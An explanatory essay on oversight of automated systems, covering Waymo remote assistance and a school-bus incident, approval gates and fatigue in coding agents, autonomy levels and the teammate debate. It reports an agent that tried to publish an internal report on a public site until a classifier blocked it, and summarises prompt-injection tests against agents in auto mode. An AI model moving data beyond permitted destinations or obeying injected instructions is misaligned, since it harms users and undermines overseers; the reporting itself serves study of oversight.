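More agents would not have prevented the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which a remote agent's advice made things worse. The car sent the agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash.

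Senator Markey's office used the case to question the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office also asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, which makes the lack of an American licence a less likely explanation. A delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have mattered because the bus was standing still. The investigation remains open, and the preliminary report does not explain the agent's mistake.

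The way agents work may make such mistakes more likely. They watch a scene for a few seconds, through the cameras of a car they were not following, and then switch to a car in another city. Waymo measures both their accuracy and their speed, which conflict when a careful answer requires rewinding the video. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain. That may improve the agent's work, but it could also make the agent a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the fault lies in a poor picture or a badly designed question.

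The case also shows a limit on the car's ability to reject advice, which protects best against advice that contradicts something the car has already established. When an agent proposes a path, the car can compare it with what its sensors detect, such as the cyclist in Waymo's video. But the car sends a question about a fact because its software has not determined the answer, so the software may have little basis for overruling the reply.

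Waymo could keep the car where it is until two agents agree that it is safe to pass, because a wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" would have kept the car waiting for perhaps a minute. If each agent wrongly cleared the car to pass a school bus once in 100 times, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so only once in 10,000 times. Two people looking at the same unclear picture would not be fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second check would also add to the queue, but school buses are rare enough to make this acceptable.

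Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. It notified regulators in December 2025 of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. The January incident suggests that such a fix also has to cover the questions a car sends and what it does with the answers.

### Whether remote agents are drivers

Waymo says that its agents do not drive, so by its account the agent in Michigan did not drive the car past the bus. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, the company said that its car is always in charge of the driving and that the agents' guidance is only "one additional input".

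Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer, but the person pressing it is still a driver. In his view, an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car steers. He says a reported Waymo mishap involved this kind of help. He also suggests that a Waymo car might count as dropping to Level 2, at which a person must supervise the driving, for the few tens of seconds when it seeks assistance.

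Waymo gives its fullest answer in its letter to Senator Markey. It says that its agents cannot steer or brake in normal service, that the car can reject what they propose, and that its requests for help are not designed to help it avoid collisions in real time. The company also cites a 2025 audit by TÜV SÜD, an outside certification firm, which confirmed that the agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance.

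That audit cannot settle the argument, because Koopman disputes the definition, which the industry wrote. Interiano says that Aurora led the effort. Not all outside observers agree with Koopman. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, describes the work as closer to air traffic control than to remote driving. Even this comparison may overstate how much the agents watch, because controllers follow the aircraft in their area, whereas Waymo's agents see a car only when it sends a request.

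The four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished help separate the two claims. A remote agent who identifies a school bus is analysing information, and one who proposes a path is helping make a decision, but the car carries out the action. Koopman is therefore right that agents share in the driving, and Waymo is right that they do not operate the car as a remote driver would.

Koopman's suggestion about Level 2 is less convincing. A Level 2 driver has to watch the road and be ready to intervene at once, but a Waymo agent cannot brake the car. Giving agents that legal role would make them responsible for hazards they could not prevent. It makes more sense to hold the company responsible for the quality of the agents' answers, just as California sends notices of traffic violations to the manufacturer.

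In the end, Koopman considers the label less important than whether the robotaxi and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together.

### The crash record of cars and agents together

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's calculation that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure means roughly three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

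The table gives injury crashes per million miles for each city, using data from Waymo. The counts include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

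Waymo's injury crash rate is fairly similar in every city, but the human benchmark in San Francisco is more than three times the one in Phoenix, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Human drivers often don't tell the police about minor injuries, which Waymo does report, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive most. It acknowledges that no comparison is perfect, but even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

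An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found similar results across about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, which left 64 crashes. Waymo's rate for these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate for injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

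The record applies to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, which California closed to the company's driverless cars in November 2026, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT quoted by Sataua, adds that the software and vehicles keep changing, so some of the miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. Newer software is probably better on average, but an update can introduce a fault that could not have appeared in millions of earlier miles.

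These figures also combine the software's performance with the agents' contribution. A car adds crash-free miles whether its software detected a hazard and stopped it safely or an agent helped it avoid trouble by explaining a road closure. Since agents do not help with sudden hazards, the software is probably the main reason for the low crash rate. The agents may have more effect on how often cars get stuck.

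Crash statistics do not include stuck cars. The nearly 1,600 stops in San Francisco and the illegal pass in Austin would not add to Waymo's injury rate, and if someone died because a stalled car delayed an ambulance, the death might not appear in the data. Waymo evidently records long stops, since city officials cited its count from the blackout. It could publish the number of long stops per million miles alongside its crash data.

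## Approval and interruption in software agents

A software agent is a program that connects a language model, which produces text and code, to tools that run commands, edit files or operate websites. When it waits for an answer, it usually delays only its own task, whereas a Waymo robotaxi waiting for a person to answer may be blocking a fire engine. The user can also often undo what a software agent has done. One job can involve hundreds of actions, so the user has to choose which ones to look at.

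### One task from plan to undo

Suppose the owner of an online bakery wants an agent to raise the delivery charge from $3 to $4. The agent first shows a plan: find every page that mentions the charge, change the price, test the checkout, publish the pages and email the customers. Mistakes are easiest to fix at this stage. The owner sees that the agent would email all 4,000 people who have ever ordered, and limits the message to those with a standing order.

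The agent needs the order records to find those customers, so it stops at an approval gate until the owner grants access. It then works alone while a progress display lists the finished steps and the current one. A few minutes later, the display shows the agent editing old invoices, which also contain a $3 charge. The owner interrupts, explains that past invoices must not change, and lets the agent continue.

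At the end, the agent shows each changed line beside the original. The owner notices that a $3 biscuit is now listed at $4, corrects the price and publishes the pages. If the checkout then fails, the owner can restore the old pages within a minute, because the software keeps earlier versions. But the owner can't take back emails once they are sent, so sending them needs an approval gate more than publishing does, even though publishing looks like the bigger step.

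*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype for studying exchanges between users and software agents. The user and the agent can write the plan together and share the work, and "action guards" hold back risky actions until the user approves them. In a test on a set of general research questions, adding a simulated user, a second program with extra information about each task, raised the agent's accuracy from about 30% to 52%. A real user who knows less, or is busy with something else, would probably improve accuracy less.

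### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. The table applies these levels to the bakery.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | At the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on demand | The owner requests each edit in turn |
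| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point | The owner writes the email while the agent edits the pages |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | The owner answers a question about whether standing orders keep the old price |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs approval | The owner sees only the request to send the emails |
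| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read its logs and switch it off | The owner reads the log the next morning |

Feng and colleagues call the user of a level 4 agent an "approver". Such an agent stops only when something important is at stake, so a user whose agent stops before every command is closer to an operator. Feng and colleagues put the coding agent Devin at level 4, and Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites, at level 2. They leave open how a designer can prevent "meaningless approvals" at level 4.

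*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels to help companies sort their agents by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels. But a user who approves everything without reading it is an observer in practice, so a company that classifies an agent by the user's intended role may give it too little scrutiny.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Without an approval gate, the expected loss from an action is the chance of an error multiplied by what the error would cost. A gate removes only the part of that loss that the person catches, and it costs something to use. So:

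net benefit of asking = (chance of an error × loss from an error × chance that the person catches it) − cost of asking

Suppose publishing the bakery's pages carries a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost $500, and reading the prompt takes $2 worth of the owner's time. The expected loss without review is $10. A perfect reviewer saves all of it, for a net benefit of $8. A reviewer who catches a tenth of errors saves only $1, so the prompt costs more than it saves. Review breaks even when the reviewer catches one error in five.

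The idea of judging whether a question is worth interrupting the user goes back at least to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described a Microsoft program called LookOut. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, offered to help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value.

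The values below are invented, and *p* is the chance that the user wants an appointment.

| Option | Value if the user wants one | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | *p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else and a question is worth only 0.6, LookOut should ask only when *p* is between 40% and 60%. If a question is worth less than 0.5, asking is never the best option.

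Horvitz also wanted wrong guesses to cause users little trouble. LookOut's offer disappeared if the user ignored it, and the program showed the whole week if it could not identify a date. An agent at the bakery could apply the same principle by drafting the email without sending it.

LookOut's questions were about what the user wanted, which the user knew. An approval gate is harder to answer because the user has to spot a mistake in someone else's work, often in a line of code. The rule for approval gates therefore has to include the chance that the user catches the error, and it matters a lot how low that chance can fall.

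### Approval as a habit

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally stopped for approval before every command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. A perfectly careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were safe, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. To find out whether users were reading them, Anthropic had to show them some commands they should reject.

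Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command was run. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

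The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. Having these testers check every command after auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

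Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the bakery example, where the expected loss is $10, a review would save $1.70 at the start of the session and 50 cents after 50 prompts, both less than the $2 cost of asking. Each unnecessary prompt also makes the user less likely to catch a mistake at the next one.

The testers probably did worse than many users would on their own work. The code wasn't theirs, they had nothing to lose, and they may have assumed that a paid study wouldn't include a real threat. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the results don't show how often auto mode blocks safe commands. Even so, a developer would have to be several times as attentive as these testers to match the software.

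Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Many of these rejections are probably refinements or changes of mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. But it suggests that users read plans, which makes plan review a better time to ask them a question than a permission prompt that follows dozens of others.

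Approvals also create a record that a person agreed. If the bakery's owner approves 60 commands and then a 61st that deletes the order records, the log will record that the owner allowed it. Approval prompts that hardly anyone reads can therefore make the user a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

### Asking only about risky actions

Users who tire of approval prompts can write rules that let certain commands run without them. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had done so. Many of the rules were much broader than they looked. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "python" allows any Python program to run, including one that deletes every file. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether.

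A safer alternative is a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where the agent can't reach anything important. The agent can work inside it without approval prompts, but someone has to configure the sandbox for every new tool. The bakery's agent could edit copies of the web pages in a sandbox, but it would have to leave the sandbox to publish them.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and unsafe, checks each action before it runs and tries to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks one, the agent usually looks for another way to do the job or asks the user a question. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

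The risk of an action often depends on where it sends data. In one case inside Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The two uploads would have looked much alike in an approval prompt, and a tired user could easily have approved the second. The classifier, which checks whether a destination is public or private, blocked the second upload.

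Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may save manual approval for their most dangerous work. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* does nearly this, using auto mode for all the code he writes but switching back to checking each step when the agent reviews other teams' code.

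A web page can also contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent that visits it. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to make 720 such attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with the permission checks off, fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The models themselves therefore provided most of the protection, and it is hard to tell from the test how much auto mode added.

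Asking even an inattentive person is worthwhile when the possible loss is large enough. If a mistake would cost the bakery $50,000 and the chance of error is 2%, a prompt that costs $2 is still worth $136, even with a reviewer as poor as the average tester. Asking less often also helps keep the reviewer alert. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that stopped only for irreversible actions would stop about twice in every 250 actions.

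### Inspecting the finished work

A user can also let the agent work without interruption and then check the result. This approach suits software because developers can test a change, compare it with the old version and reject it before any customer sees it. At Google, for example, AI generated 75% of new code, up from half in autumn 2025, and human developers then reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

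The reviewer sees the work as a whole, which makes some mistakes easier to notice. The bakery's owner might approve an edit to a file called "prices" with little thought, but would be more likely to notice the $4 biscuit in a list of final prices. The owner also chooses when to review, so the agent doesn't have to stop and wait for them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a main drawback of step-by-step approval is that the user can't start a large task and leave.

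But inspection comes too late to recover anything that has already left the system, such as a leaked password. Inspection also gets harder as the agent produces more. A developer who approves 2,000 changed lines in five minutes has probably read them no more carefully than the testers read their prompts. And a misunderstanding in the first minute may have spoiled three hours of work by the time anyone reviews it.

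Plan review catches misunderstandings, a gate before irreversible actions limits the damage from mistakes, and a final inspection catches faults in the product. Approving every command poorly duplicates some of this work. It still makes sense for someone learning what an agent does, or for a short job on a system where almost any command could cause serious damage.

### How people supervise agents in practice

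Users seem to rely less on step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

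Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction. Users who have turned off approvals also have to interrupt the agent to stop an action they could previously have rejected at a prompt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), while 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

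On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were for approval or confirmation. These stops resemble the requests that Waymo's cars send, and they have the same weakness, since an agent won't stop for a mistake it doesn't detect.

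Interrupting an agent also depends on someone watching it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to follow, but the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The engineer who checks other teams' code step by step usually runs three or four sessions of his own at once and looks in on them when needed. He can still inspect their output, but he can't reliably stop a mistake as it happens.

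Among agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model and found that the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The data were also collected before auto mode was introduced.

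How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it fails. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, compared with 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the results varied widely by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

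When four out of five of an agent's results are good, a researcher can let it finish and then look for the bad one. When only one in four is good, it may be quicker to work alongside the agent from the start. An overall success rate of 46% doesn't show this difference, so a company that sets one approval policy for all its agents will probably interrupt some too often and others too rarely.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating parts of the company's AI research, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That is more human involvement than Google's share of AI-written code might suggest. Both figures can be true because an agent can write every line of a change while a developer tells it what to build and corrects it.

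### The argument against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue against building fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance. They reason that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control, and that safety risks are the most serious because people could die. They would keep agents partly autonomous, with people able to limit and override them.

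Whether such agents already exist depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that none are yet in operation, but Feng and colleagues gave two research systems as examples of level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which runs experiments and writes papers. Voyager can do little harm inside a game, however autonomous it is, so the level of autonomy is a poor measure of risk unless it is considered together with what the agent can access.

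Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action an agent takes would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that regulators should look at whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and agents that run for hours use more of what Anthropic sells.

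In the experiment with dangerous commands, taking away a person's decisions made the outcome safer, but this doesn't contradict Mitchell and colleagues. The testers had already given up most of their control by approving commands without reading them. Auto mode replaced a check that hardly worked with one that worked better, and it kept limits that the agent cannot override. For example, the agent cannot send code or passwords outside the company unless the user leaves auto mode or runs the command personally. By Mitchell and colleagues' definition, an agent with such limits isn't fully autonomous.

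The two sides therefore disagree less about coding agents than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers depend on. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is strongest in such cases, where one mistake can do great harm before anyone sees the result. It gives the least support to adding more prompts, because people gain control from a prompt only if they read it.

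Software development accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, but software is easier to check than most other work. A developer can test a change to a checkout page in seconds and restore the old page if it fails. A lawyer who receives a 40-page contract from an agent has to read all of it, and may not discover a bad clause until the other side relies on it in court.

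## Machines designed as teammates

Some designers try to build software that flags the difficult parts of its work, as a good colleague would. For example, a lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by a junior colleague can ask which clauses were hard to write and check those first. A good colleague will have pointed them out already. Other designers give software a friendly manner, or just a name and a job title, and call it a teammate.

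A machine with no name or personality may coordinate well with people, and giving it a name may change how they treat it without making it more useful.

### What teamwork requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts with how people work together. Teammates enter a "Basic Compact", usually without discussing it. They accept a shared goal, put up with some inconvenience to reach it and give notice if they intend to drop out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to warn others that he or she will no longer follow the usual rules. Teammates must also be able to predict and redirect each other, and they need common ground, which is their shared relevant knowledge and assumptions.

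Common ground takes effort even among people. During an Army exercise, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check.

The ten challenges describe what a designer would have to build to meet these requirements. The table applies the challenges to the delivery robot and the restaurant kitchen.

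| Challenge | What it would mean for the robot |
|---|---|
| Basic Compact | It tells the kitchen if it can't finish a delivery |
| Adequate models | Its software can work out that the kitchen is behind |
| Predictability | It leaves at the expected time and stops in the expected place |
| Directability | Staff can change its destination during a trip |
| Revealing status and intentions | It shows its position, battery charge and next stop |
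| Interpreting signals | It responds to a cook who waves at it to wait |
| Goal negotiation | It can propose which of two late orders to take first |
| Collaborative planning | Staff can revise a plan that is half finished |
| Attention management | It reports a blocked street but not every kerb |
| Cost control | It sends one useful message and not five |

Meeting one challenge can make another harder. Klein and colleagues warned that a more adaptable machine can be less predictable, and that people may then be reluctant to adapt their habits to it. Suppose the software learns that Friday orders are usually ready early, and the robot starts leaving at 6.05 instead of 6.10. A cook who has learned to finish the food at 6.10 will miss the robot.

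Signals about difficulty are especially hard to design. The usual solution is an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to sound too early or too late because it ignores the circumstances. A warning at 20% battery is a nuisance when the robot is 100 metres from its charger, and may come too late when it is three kilometres away.

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could take on the full Basic Compact, but that machines might eventually be teammates in the way a young child or a novice can be. Language models have since made some of the challenges easier. A coding agent, for example, can discuss goals in ordinary language, but it is less predictable than older software because the same request can produce different plans on different days.

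### Coactive design

Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich, who helped write the ten challenges, later helped develop an engineering method based on them. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) objects to the common practice of splitting a job into tasks and giving each one to either the person or the machine, on the grounds that this misses the tasks the two have to do together.

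Johnson and colleagues' method starts from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine rely on each other. Some dependencies are hard, meaning the job would fail without them. For example, a delivery robot with no arms needs someone to load the food. Soft dependencies are optional but helpful. The same robot could report that it has started to rain, so that the cook seals the bags. The researchers suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how they handle soft dependencies.

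To support a dependency, a designer has to provide some combination of observability, predictability and directability. A 2001 robot by Terrence Fong illustrates all three. When its software could not determine whether the robot could drive past an obstacle, it sent the operator a picture and a yes-or-no question. The operator had to be able to see the obstacle (observability), count on getting the question before the robot drove on (predictability), and change what the robot did by answering (directability). Waymo's requests for help follow much the same pattern.

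Johnson and colleagues tested the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas, which had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and drive a car. DARPA imposed a delay of at least half a second and restricted the flow of data, partly to encourage teams to make the robot autonomous.

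For each part of a job, the method rates how well each party could do it alone and how much the other could help. The table summarises part of the analysis for picking up the hose.

| Part of the task | Robot | Operator | The team's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the hose | Unable | Easy on video | The operator marks the hose's position with a virtual one on the screen |
| Balancing while walking | Able | Little help, because of the delay | Engineers concentrate on making the walking software reliable |
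| Positioning the hand | Unreliable | Unreliable | Either can try, and the operator can correct the robot |
| Checking the grip | Unable | Able, from the right angle | The operator can view a 3D model from any side |

The team also recorded scripts, which were sequences of movements for jobs such as grasping the hose. At first the robot played each script from start to finish. This often failed because the robot could not check its grip and the operator had no chance to. The team then let the operator preview each step, but a bad step still meant abandoning the script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip steps. Over five attempts at the hose task, the team ran 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

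The team won with 52 of a possible 60 points, against 39 for the runner-up, even though its robot fell 12 times. One win isn't enough to tell how much of the result was due to the method and how much to the skill of the engineers, who had also invented the method. The successive versions of the scripts are more informative, because the task stayed the same while the operator's ability to see and change the next step improved.

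Atlas had arms and legs, but its signals were nothing like a colleague's. On the operator's screen, a virtual arm turned green if the real arm could reach a position and red if it could not. Johnson and colleagues call such a robot a teammate, but Shneiderman could reasonably call it a tool with high levels of both automation and human control.

### Shneiderman's objections

In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book on human-centred AI, Shneiderman accepts that users may call their computers teammates, but he objects to designers who use human teamwork as their model.

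One reason is that machines can't be held responsible for what they do. Shneiderman thinks word choice can obscure this, and he approves of the US Air Force's switch to calling its drones "remotely piloted", which makes it clearer that a person is responsible.

He also thinks that making machines imitate people wastes abilities that people lack, such as searching huge databases or detecting things beyond the human senses. His example is a rescue robot whose designers wanted it to describe its video images to the operators in text messages. If a message read "person lying beside a wall", the operators would still need to know whether the wall was leaning, whether the person was moving and whether a stretcher would fit through the gap. A photograph could show most of this at a glance. Text would take several more sentences, and the software would have to predict which details mattered. People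 describe scenes in words because they can't transmit what they see, so the designers had copied a human limitation that the robot didn't have.

Text is still useful. A 100-character message takes up about 100 bytes, perhaps a thousandth of the size of a compressed photograph, which could matter if rubble is blocking the signal. Someone operating a dozen robots also can't watch every camera, but can use short messages to decide which pictures to open for detail.

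Shneiderman's point about creativity is weaker. He argues that people are the creative force behind science and art, and that scientific papers have human authors no matter how much equipment the work required. But the person who gets credit may not have done the creative work. A marketing manager, for example, could receive full credit for a slogan that a language model wrote.

Shneiderman also expects the teammate model to disappoint people. He quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." They reasoned that the word "teammate" leads people to expect a machine to fill a human role, and that people react badly when it does not. Nass's earlier experiments at Stanford showed that people respond socially to computers with human-like designs. Shneiderman calls it "Nass's fallacy" to conclude from this that designers should make machines human-like.

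### Teamwork without human likeness

*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reviews the replies to Shneiderman. The main reply is that he confuses a teammate of humans with a human teammate. Some researchers prefer to compare AI with working animals, such as dogs that search for survivors or explosives.

Johnson and colleagues use a guide dog to explain interdependence. A blind person needs the dog to find a safe path, and the dog needs the person to choose where to go. The dog can't be held legally responsible for an accident, and it would be much less useful if it behaved like a human guide. Shneiderman's first two objections would therefore apply to the dog too, yet few people would deny that the pair work as a team. The objections count against imitating people and shifting blame to machines, but not against designing machines to coordinate.

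The skills of a teammate don't require a face or a voice. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) lists the main design issues as a code of conduct, delegation, autonomy and control, intelligibility, common ground, and offering and requesting help.

McCarthy reports another complaint that advocates of tools rely on simple examples such as cameras and navigation devices. Unlike a camera, which does not need to keep track of what else the photographer is doing, an agent that works for hours on a shared project has to adapt when the goal changes and give notice if it falls behind. The criticism is fair for the camera example, but Shneiderman also discusses the Mars rovers, which are complex.

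The US National Academies took a middle position in *Human-AI Teaming*, a 2022 report for the Air Force. The committee, chaired by the engineer Mica Endsley, found the idea of a team useful because it draws attention to how people and AI depend on each other. But it concluded that people should be in charge, for ethical as well as practical reasons. Shneiderman also wants people in charge, so the two sides disagree more about the word "team" than about who should have the final say.

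McCarthy also advises designers to assume that people will treat AI as a teammate whatever its makers call it, because people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines. This advice differs from Nass's fallacy because a designer can, for example, time a medication reminder considerately, knowing that an interruption may seem rude, without encouraging the patient to think that the software cares.

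Other researchers would drop the words "tool" and "teammate" and measure how well the person and machine perform together. McCarthy favours this kind of measurement, although he still finds the teammate model compelling. He cites an experiment on identifying chemical compounds in which chemists were right about 66% of the time and the software about 72%, but the software reached about 76% when chemists' intuition guided its choice of data. The debate continues in the essay collection *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025).

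### Experiments with AI as a partner

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In the experiment, 776 professionals worked on real product-development problems, either alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. The table shows how much better the other groups' solutions were than those of people working alone without AI, in standard deviations.

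| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Baseline | +0.37 |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also broadened people's proposals, as a colleague from another department might. Without it, technical specialists tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with it both groups proposed a more balanced mix. This is further evidence against treating people as the only source of creative ideas.

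Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, take the experiment as a sign that the benefits of using AI and of working with another person can add up. The averages barely support this, since a second person improved the result by 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce exceptionally good solutions.

The experiment compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not, so it shows the value of a capable assistant. Despite its title, it did not test a teammate design, and the assistant might have been just as useful if everyone had thought of it as a tool.

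Harang Ju and Sinan Aral gave the AI a more active part in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025). They assigned 2,310 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. The agents could message their partners and edit text and images in a shared workspace. The teams made 11,138 advertisements.

People with an AI partner sent fewer social messages and made 60% more advertisements per worker than people with a human partner. If "worker" means only the people, a person and an agent still made about a fifth fewer advertisements than two people did. The human-AI teams wrote better text, but the all-human teams made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, where they got about five million views, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. A company would probably still prefer the AI partner, because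 the second person could work on something else.

Adding AI to a team can also make coordination worse. Farach and colleagues cite research in which doing so often reduced communication and trust. In their own experiment, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap worked in pairs on a plan for adopting AI, all with access to Microsoft's Copilot. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to meet online, discuss the plan aloud and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to follow this procedure produced far fewer documents, and of lower quality.

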